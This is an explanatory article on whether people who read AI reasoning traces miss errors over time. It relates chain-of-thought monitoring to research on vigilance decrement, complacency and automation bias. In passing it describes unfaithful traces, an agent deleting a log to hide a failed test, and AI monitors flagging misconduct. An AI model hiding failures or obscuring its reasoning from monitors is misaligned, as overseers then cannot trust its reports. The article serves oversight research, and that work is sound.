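# Do people get worse at finding errors in AI reasoning traces, as they do when monitoring automation?

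## What is a reasoning trace, and who reads one to check on an AI?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes before its final answer or between its actions. In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and sometimes starts again. Most of it is in ordinary language, so people can read it to look for mistakes and for signs that the model is doing something it should not.

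Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s. People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, which researchers call the vigilance decrement, and people who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less. Reading traces for faults resembles this work in at least one way, because nearly all of the text is harmless. It is less clear that trace readers fail in the same ways, since, unlike radar operators, they can slow down or reread a passage.

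### How a model produces a trace, and how much of it users see

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and picks one. That token joins the text and the network runs again. A single run does a limited amount of computation, but every later run can use the intermediate results the model has already written down, so the model can spread a long calculation over thousands of tokens. When a model works as an agent that runs code, searches the web or operates other software, it can write more reasoning between tool uses.

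Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally see the full reasoning trace. OpenAI says in its developer guide that it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens, but customers can request a summary. According to *Thinking*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes a summary of it, and Claude 5 and later models by default return no thinking text, only an encrypted copy that the customer's software passes back so that the conversation can continue. Customers pay for the full hidden text either way. Google's practice seems somewhat different. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, lists a view of the thinking process in Google's Agent Studio console. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own machines can see every token.

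*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why the developers hold traces back. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that isn't in the final answer.

Whether a reader sees a trace or a summary of it makes a large difference to finding errors. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary is a few lines of Euclid's algorithm, and a reader can check every line. A summary of a long trace has to leave most of it out. Because a second model writes the summary, an error in the original trace may not appear there, and the second model may add an error of its own. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, make a related distinction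 between the trace itself and its "representation", the form in which users see it.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing tokens, while the words do not describe that computation. The trace may also carry information in word choices and orderings that an ordinary reader would not notice. When Anthropic first showed users Claude's thought process, it warned that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of their written thinking.

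Monitorability is how well a monitor, human or machine, can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one test in which researchers change something in an agent's input, measure whether the agent's behaviour changes, and then measure whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in the reasoning. Some definitions are wider. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts actions, outputs and any other available evidence along with the trace.

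A trace can be unfaithful in one place and still reveal misbehavior in another. Suppose an agent's trace contains a made-up justification for some arithmetic, along with a plan to delete a log file so that nobody notices a failed test. A monitor would still catch the deletion. Conversely, a faithful trace could be written in a shorthand that no person can follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore leaves faithfulness out of its measure and scores legibility, meaning whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. The score is a lower bound on monitorability, because a machine might get more out of the same text than a person does.

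Monitorability appears to be falling. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report of "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. They also cite Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces remain legible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. This complicates comparisons with older research on human monitoring, because if people catch fewer errors in traces in 2027 than they did in 2025, the cause may be a change in the traces rather than in the readers.

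### Who reads traces, and what they look for

A mistake is a wrong step, such as a miscalculation, a false premise, or a case the model overlooked. Misconduct covers attempts to deceive, to tamper with a test, or to take actions that nobody authorised. A reader can check a suspected mistake against the problem itself, so faithfulness hardly matters, since an invalid step in a written proof is invalid whether or not it produced the answer. A reader looking for misconduct depends much more on what the model happened to write down. Checking the steps one by one can also miss a plan to cheat, because each step may be sound reasoning.

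The largest group of readers is probably users who want to know whether an answer is right. Model developers first encouraged step-by-step reasoning because it improved performance, but Lim and colleagues point out that people now treat the resulting text as an explanation and use it to decide whether a response is correct and trustworthy. These users are mostly looking for mistakes, and with the leading closed models they usually see only a summary of the reasoning. Someone who has given a coding agent access to a company's systems also has good reason to look for misconduct by the agent, but this is hard for a user who sees only a summary or no reasoning at all.

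When AI developers check traces internally, they are usually looking for misconduct, and the first reader is usually a monitor, an AI model that reads traces and flags suspicious ones. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical to have one frontier agent review another's actions and reasoning text. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe AI monitors as the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally. A flag can trigger an automatic block or a review by a person, who has to decide whether the flag is correct. Because the monitor selects the traces this person reviews, suspicious ones are much more common among them than among all traces.

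Researchers who audit a model read fewer traces, more closely, and often in raw form. Davies and Bearman cite METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For a pilot assessment of frontier risks, the participating developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw traces. Auditors may look for mistakes, but the safety argument for giving them access is about detecting misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading traces for the intent to misbehave, but called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement whose signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even experts with full access may need help understanding the language in traces. In one report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original traces, presumably, Davies and Bearman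 suggest, because readers would have struggled with the originals.

So in 2026, users commonly look for mistakes, reviewers look for misconduct among flagged cases, and researchers look for misconduct in raw traces. Evidence about one group does not automatically apply to the others. For example, every flawed trace in the experiment by Lim and colleagues contained either a wrong calculation or a false premise, so their results apply to users checking an answer and only indirectly to reviewers deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

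### How long reading takes

OpenAI tells developers that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. It recommends that they reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. A trace of 20,000 tokens is therefore long but within the expected range. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a trace of that length is about 15,000 words.

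For reading speed the best source is Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, who pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated an average of 238 words a minute for adults reading English non-fiction silently. At that speed:

15,000 words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 63 minutes

Most adults fall between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the range is roughly 50 to 86 minutes.

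Those figures are for reading with ordinary comprehension, and a person looking for errors is likely to be slower. Brysbaert reviews some older tests that are closer to this task, in which students read short paragraphs and marked a word that spoiled the sense. They read easy material at about 309 words a minute. On college-level paragraphs the average was 212 in one test, and in another it was 154 for students tested in 1928 and 130 for students tested in 1978. At those three slower speeds, 15,000 words would take about 71, 97 and 115 minutes. Spotting an odd word is also much easier than checking a proof or a piece of code. The rule of thumb for converting tokens to words is less reliable for traces with a lot of code or mathematics, since symbols use up tokens without adding words, so the conversion could be off in either direction.

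Reading one trace straight through, without checking anything, therefore takes roughly an hour. A person who read for eight hours without a break would finish seven traces. Readers can go faster, but Brysbaert finds no evidence of intermediate modes between normal reading and scanning for particular words, so a reviewer who gets through 20,000 tokens in ten minutes has scanned the trace rather than read it.

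Shorter traces would save time but might be harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites an earlier finding by Guan and colleagues that longer traces are generally more monitorable, but a person has no time to read the extra text. Most traces are also not nearly this long. A trace of 400 tokens takes little more than a minute to read, and the ones that Lim and colleagues showed their participants averaged just under four steps.

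### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reader checking a trace either flags it as flawed or passes it as sound. Flagging a flawed trace is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound trace is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of flawed traces the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound traces the reader flags.

It is tempting to judge readers by hit rate alone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain why this is a mistake, using signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. Suppose that every trace arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Flawed traces arouse more on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap, like two bell curves on the same axis. The reader flags a trace when suspicion passes some threshold. Performance then depends on two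 separate quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, or how well the reader tells flawed items from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, or how much evidence the reader needs before flagging. If the two curves are normal and equally wide, both follow from the hit and false-alarm rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

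Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A reader who cannot tell flawed traces from sound ones at all has a d′ of 0. A c of 0 means the threshold is halfway between the two curves, and a positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag traces.

A hypothetical reader sees 100 flawed and 100 sound traces on Monday and flags 80 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones. By Friday, the number of flawed traces the reader flags has fallen to 60. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

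| | Flawed traces flagged (of 100) | Sound traces flagged (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Friday, lower sensitivity | 60 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Friday, stricter criterion | 60 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.81 |

A reader whose sensitivity has dropped may be tired and no longer following the algebra, so flawed and sound traces have started to look alike. A reader with a stricter criterion can tell them apart as well as ever but now flags a trace only when sure, perhaps because a manager complained about false alarms. Both readers have a hit rate of 60%, so they can be distinguished only by their false alarm rates. They also need different remedies, since rest might help the tired reader but would do little for the cautious one.

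The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all traces that are flawed. On Monday half of the traces were flawed, and 80 of the 90 flags were correct. Suppose the reader, with Monday's hit and false-alarm rates, checks 1,000 traces of which only 10 are flawed. The reader will flag 8 of the flawed traces and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so about one flag in thirteen will be correct. Under the stricter criterion, the reader would catch only 6 flawed traces but raise only about 30 false alarms, and one flag in six would be correct.

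Measuring these quantities takes some care when errors are rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that people raise very few false alarms in classic watch-keeping tasks. If the false-alarm rate starts near zero, it has no room to fall, so researchers can't tell from the data whether a reader has become more cautious about reporting errors or less able to find them. An experiment on trace readers needs enough sound traces, and ones hard enough to judge, for some false alarms to occur.

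## Why do people miss rare events on a long watch?

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators in British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched their screens, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In 1948 he published experiments that used a laboratory substitute for the radar, now known as the Clock Test.

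In Mackworth's clock test, a 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the watcher had to report. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. The longest watch lasted two hours, so a watcher had to find 72 skips among roughly 7,200 movements.

Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with army tank crews in mind. A half-hour break restored it. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Detection can decline much sooner on demanding tasks. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe one in which people watch a stream of pictures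 for any that stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest, and detection drops within three minutes.

These are group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual watchers rarely follow the smooth average curve, so it is a poor guide to when a particular person will start missing events.

### Three ways to miss a target

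In signal detection terms, hits can fall because sensitivity (d′) has dropped or because the criterion (c) has become stricter. In 1963, Jerison and Pickett raised another possibility, that the watcher is not taking in the display at all. Someone who looks away, dozes or daydreams for a few minutes misses every target in that time and raises no false alarms.

In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that gaps in attention look very much like a drop in sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion. Suppose that a watcher who is paying attention reports 80% of targets and 10% of non-targets, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.12 and a criterion (c) of 0.22. If the watcher then daydreams for a quarter of the time and reports nothing during those spells, the hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 7.5%, which gives a d′ of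 1.69 and a c of 0.59. A researcher would conclude that the watcher had become worse at recognising targets and more reluctant to report them, even though neither had changed while the watcher was paying attention.

### The dispute since 1963

Two 1963 studies applied signal detection theory to long watches and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory used sounds and lights as targets and concluded that watchers' criterion for reporting a target became stricter over time, while their sensitivity did not change. However, hits did not decline in their study, so there was no real decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand as targets and found that sensitivity (d′) fell as the watch went on. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where watchers had to choose an answer every time, so reluctance to report could not explain the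 decline.

Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965, in which a light flashed every 3.5 seconds and people had to spot slightly brighter flashes. Sensitivity (d′) again held steady. They suggested that it might drop only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate think this is highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen d′ fall in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were between those in difficulty.

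For a while, most of the evidence favoured a stricter criterion over a loss of sensitivity as the explanation. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson reviewed more than ten studies that found no loss of sensitivity. Swets returned to the question in 1977 and found that the criterion consistently became stricter, which often accounted for the whole decline in hits. Where sensitivity (d′) did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

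A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and sensitivity declined during the watch in the vast majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71 standard deviations. They concluded that watchers do become worse at telling targets from non-targets, and in many more kinds of task than researchers had believed.

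In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this, arguing that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks could be an artefact of very low false-alarm rates. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017) that Thomson's group had misinterpreted earlier research and misapplied it to their own study. Klein and Feltmate agree that the 2016 paper leaves out large parts of the literature, but accept that the artefact is real.

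### Why low false-alarm rates cause trouble

When false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter criterion can lower only the hit rate, so the calculated d′ falls as if sensitivity had dropped.

Suppose a watcher's true d′ stays at 3.5 while the criterion rises from 1.25 to 1.75. The hit rate drops from 69% to 50%. In a block of 300 non-targets, the expected number of false alarms drops from 0.4 to less than 0.1, so most watchers will raise none in either block. A rate of zero has no finite z-score, so researchers commonly substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm. That puts the same false-alarm rate into both calculations. The measured d′ then falls from about 3.4 to 2.9, although the watcher's ability hasn't changed.

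Switching to another measure does not necessarily help. Many vigilance studies report A′ instead of d′, but Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, regardless of the true sensitivity.

A better method is to vary how strong the targets are and plot the share of "yes" answers against target strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain that a stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses of attention show up at its ends, because a person who isn't looking will miss even an obvious target.

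Studies using these curves have mostly found stricter criteria and more lapses, though McCarley and Yamani found some loss of sensitivity in 2021. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger experiment in which 356 people judged the distance between pairs of small marks in moving visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 pairs a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against one and clear evidence of a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses. They also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

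The best current evidence suggests that people on a long watch mostly become less willing to report what they see and more likely to stop looking. Klein and Feltmate still think we shouldn't rule out sensitivity loss in every situation. That seems right, since most of the newer experiments are short and use only a few kinds of display.

### Event rate and other features of the task

The event rate, which is the number of items per minute including both targets and non-targets, may explain the conflicting results. In an experiment with flashes of light, Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity (d′) fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly and held steady when they came slowly. By 1971 Broadbent had accepted a similar rule, that fast tasks with brief targets reduce sensitivity, while slow ones only make the criterion stricter. He added that detection does not decline if targets stay in view.

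Parasuraman narrowed the rule in 1979 by distinguishing successive tasks from simultaneous ones. In his successive task, people listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of identical ones, so they had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the successive task at the faster rate.

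The 1995 meta-analysis does not fit Parasuraman's rule very well. Some of its results show sensitivity falling more steeply at higher event rates, but the largest average loss, 0.91, was in slow, simultaneous tasks with sensory targets, where the rule predicts none. That average comes from only seven conditions, and low false-alarm rates may have distorted the figures. Klein and Feltmate recommend redoing the whole classification with methods that avoid this distortion.

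A higher event rate also lowers the hit rate, whether or not d′ changes. Adding non-targets raises the event rate but also makes targets a smaller share of the items, which could itself make them harder to detect. The National Academies chapter cites several experiments that kept this share constant, and detection was still worse at the higher rate.

The same chapter reports that people do better with sounds than with sights, and with targets that are stronger, last longer (up to about four seconds) or appear at predictable times and places. They do worse when items arrive at irregular intervals, apparently because they lose the short rests between items. Complexity has no consistent effect. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, detection declined from the first target. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours,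 although watchers missed many targets throughout.

Hemmerich and colleagues add that control over the pace can help. Text on a page stays in view, and readers normally set their own pace. Both are reasons to expect performance to decline less over time in reading than in Mackworth's task.

### Too much work or too little?

According to overload theories, a watcher has to keep making difficult judgments with almost no rest, which uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) defended this view in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, using questionnaires on workload and stress. In other studies with the same workload questionnaire, people rated vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic or memory search.

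Performance data also offer some support. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes an experiment in which people responded to every item except the rare target, the reverse of the usual task. In a demanding version, the rate at which they correctly held back fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks, while in an easier version it stayed at about 65%.

Underload theories attribute the decline to boredom. A monotonous task does not hold attention, so people begin to do it mindlessly or think about something else. As evidence, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people reported more off-task thoughts as the session went on, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. One experiment found a clear decline in performance over time at low and high workload but none in between, which would fit both underload and overload theories.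 Later studies have not always replicated this result.

Other accounts don't assume that mental capacity runs out. Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015 that it stays constant, but people gradually lose control over how they use it, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. The opportunity-cost account holds that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, and that a task in which almost nothing happens becomes harder to justify. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people respond to targets while doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. Their results gave some support to overload, underload and opportunity cost, depending on the measure and on how fast the targets came. Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation will ever cover all the data.

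Hancock argues that the decline in detection over a long watch is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose a watch that nobody would choose. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance. But they also mention a study of people reading mammograms in which sensitivity did not decline with time, and they suggest that the high stakes may be the reason.

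### When the target is a meaning

Most of this research used lights, sounds and clock hands. A smaller group of experiments used words or numbers that the watcher had to understand before judging. These tasks are closer to checking text, and their results are much less consistent.

Thomson's group designed the best-known word task for their 2016 paper. Words appear one at a time for a fifth of a second, with just over a second between them, and people respond whenever a word names a four-legged creature, such as "llama" or "squirrel". Ten words in every hundred are targets. In the standard version, the other ninety name things like "phone" or "apple". In the lure version, ten of those ninety name animals without four legs, such as "canary" or "lobster". The lures are meant to produce enough false alarms for a proper analysis.

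People who did this task online detected fewer targets as time went on. Their sensitivity seemed to fall when Thomson's group counted all responses together, but not when the group compared only targets with lures. In both analyses, people's criterion for reporting a target became stricter.

Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students and a session of about 12 minutes. Hits fell again, slightly in the standard version and more sharply in the lure version, where they partly recovered towards the end. Responses became slower and the criterion stricter. Sensitivity rose on both d′ and A′, so the students were getting better at telling four-legged creatures from everything else while reporting fewer of them. Fraulini and colleagues argue that any single sensitivity figure for the lure version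 is hard to interpret, because a person may apply one standard to "llama" against "lobster" and another to "llama" against "phone".

Gyles and colleagues told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers watching four servers. Every 1.5 seconds a new set of four three-digit readings appeared, and participants pressed a key if the set looked malicious, meaning its average was too high. Individual readings varied a lot, so participants had to judge the average, and even a perfect judge would have made some mistakes. One set in five was malicious.

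Over 12 minutes, the performance of the 180 people in the analysis hardly declined. Their hit rate fell by one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and their false-alarm rate barely changed. Gyles and colleagues fitted a model to the data and estimated that the share of trials on which people were not paying attention rose from about 5% to 7%. People also became less inclined to choose "malicious" when guessing, and their estimates of the average became more accurate. The improvement in accuracy partly offset the added inattention, and both changes were small.

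Earlier studies with numbers gave conflicting results. In 1984 Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and asked them to report any pair that differed by no more than one. Detection declined over time, but it improved over time when the digits also had to sum to between 4 and 14. In 1987 Loeb and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement. Gyles and colleagues suspect that some of these tasks were unsuitable for signal detection analysis, because nobody who looks properly at two digits is unsure whether they differ by one, so errors are more likely to be slips or guesses. In other supposedly cognitive tasks, people had to pick out letters among distractors or digits covered in visual noise, so eyesight may have limited their performance.

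These experiments suggest that people do get worse at detecting meanings over time, but often only slightly, at least over 12 minutes. The task is still very different from reading an argument, because each item disappears within a second or two and doesn't depend on what came before.

### Misses without a long watch

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Participants looked at pictures of overlapping objects on a noisy background and said whether any of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

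Participants could stop searching whenever they chose, and when tools were rare they gave up sooner, often in less time than it took on average to find a tool. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues with simulated X-rays of luggage found that rarity made people's criterion for reporting a target stricter but left their sensitivity about the same. Fleck and Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many misses happened because people had got used to answering "no" and pressed the wrong key, since most of the extra misses for rare targets went away when participants could correct their last answer. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe offered the same option in a luggage search in 2009, people still missed many of the rare targets.

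The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement are easy to confuse because a classic watch is long and its targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert separated them in 2010 by making weapons more common and then rarer again over 1,000 simulated bags. The criterion shifted with prevalence in both directions, while d′ did not. Tiredness would not explain this shift, because it builds up over a session and would not go away when weapons became more common. Detection can also decline over time when targets are fairly common. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports a robust decline at target rates of 10%, 15% and 20% among 56 people who looked for pictures that stayed on screen too long. Someone who reads traces in short sessions with plenty of rest might therefore avoid the decrement and still miss errors because they are rare.

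The two effects may share a mechanism. Craig proposed in 1978 that people begin a watch by overestimating how many targets there will be, then respond less and less often until their responses are about as frequent as the targets. He found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. If he is right, part of the vigilance decrement comes from people learning that targets are rare, but this doesn't explain why lapses of attention also become more common.

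*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports an experiment in which both effects may occur. People did the same monitoring task with either 16 or 2 targets in each 110-second block. In the first block, they missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. The miss rate for frequent targets then fell to about 17%, while the rate for rare targets kept rising and reached 76% in the final block. With only two targets per block, the 40% and 76% are rough estimates, but from the fourth block onwards there was good evidence that people missed a larger share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones.

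## What happens when people supervise a machine that is usually right?

In Mackworth's experiments, people searched for the targets themselves. In a modern cockpit or chemical plant, machines do much of the watching and controlling, and a person checks that they work properly. Someone reading a reasoning trace is in a similar position, because the model has already done the work, usually correctly.

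Psychologists and engineers have studied three problems with this kind of supervision. People may check the machine less than its risks warrant (complacency). They may rely on its advice, or on the lack of a warning, instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). After a long time not doing the task themselves, they may be slow to notice a failure and poor at taking over (the out-of-the-loop problem).

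### Complacency

Investigators have listed complacency among the causes of several major aviation incidents. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. They tested 40 people in four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer flight simulation. People steered to stay on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and people were supposed to catch those. For some people, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

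After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of later research, reports that people detected more than 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand, and substantially fewer once the routine took over and they had other tasks to do.

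People probably took the changing routine for granted less, because its bad spells reminded them that it could fail. But the experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show whether people check a more reliable machine less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a different experiment, which varied how reliable the machine was. People caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand.

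Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the routine and do nothing else. Detection was then very good, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Mackworth's watchers also had only one task, but their detection fell. This difference is the main reason to think complacency is distinct from the vigilance decrement. People in the 1993 study did badly only when they had other things to do, so they had probably moved their attention to the tasks that no machine was handling.

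Merritt and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies that support this explanation. In these studies, people who missed a machine's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the machine was doing. These misses resemble the lapses of attention that Jerison and Pickett described. However, when two research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, people still became complacent. People can apparently have the display in front of them without paying attention to it.

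Evidence from driving is less consistent. In some earlier studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but findings conflict on whether automation changes their mental workload (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

It is also hard to say when someone is being complacent. If every missed failure counts as complacency, complacency can't explain why people miss failures. Some researchers therefore compare how often a person checks with how often they ought to check, which may not be very often if the machine is reliable. Merritt and colleagues looked for people with a general tendency to check too little by asking 475 online respondents about their attitudes to monitoring machines. The answers had an absolute correlation of 0.42 with how often the respondents said they would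 check a machine in imagined situations. Nobody observed them checking a real machine, so the questionnaire is not yet a good way to choose people to review traces.

If the 1993 results apply to reasoning traces, a programmer who glances at an agent's reasoning while writing other code is more likely to become complacent than a reviewer whose only job is to read it.

### Automation bias

People who use an automated aid can make two kinds of mistake. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a reviewer passes a flawed reasoning trace because a machine monitor passed it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer agrees with a monitor that flagged a sound trace.

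*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computerised aid with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving circle, which needed the most constant attention, while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in all.

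Half of the students also had the aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended what to do. It did not announce six of the events, and it recommended the wrong action for another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. The average results per student were as follows.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
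|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no aid to follow) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them never followed a wrong recommendation, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

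Both groups faced the same events for the same length of time, so the length of the watch cannot explain the difference between them. Skitka concludes in *Automation* that errors of omission come from having the aid rather than from a general tendency to be inattentive.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 5.6 of those 12, and students without it to about 11.8 (found by subtracting the first row of the table from the last). Over all 100 events, though, the aid raised the average score by five. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade report on the experiment, said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Whether they should depends on how much worse it is to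 miss one of those 12 events than one of the others, and a count of correct answers gives every event equal weight.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. So telling reviewers that a machine monitor makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check its verdicts.

This experiment applies only partly to reading, because the students were busy with the joystick throughout and a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds.

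### Attention as a common cause

Complacency and errors of omission look alike because in both a person fails to notice something that a machine has missed. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

According to this account, people with several tasks give less attention to the ones the machine is handling. If the machine fails to report a problem, they miss it. If it gives bad advice, they may not look at the evidence against that advice, or may look at it without taking it in.

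Skitka's results fit this account only partly. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they should have followed the circle better than the other group did. They did not, and the two groups rated the work as equally difficult. The attention of the students with the aid may have gone to unrelated thoughts instead. Gouraud and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. The pilots tended to think about other things rather than use the time to plan ahead.

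That study is a reason to be cautious about the good single-task results from 1993, because a reviewer whose only task is reading traces can still let their mind wander. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that complacency and mind-wandering are closely linked, but say it isn't clear which leads to the other.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They said that automation bias affects both groups too, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This last claim seems too strong, because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a study of two-person crews and people working alone that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission.

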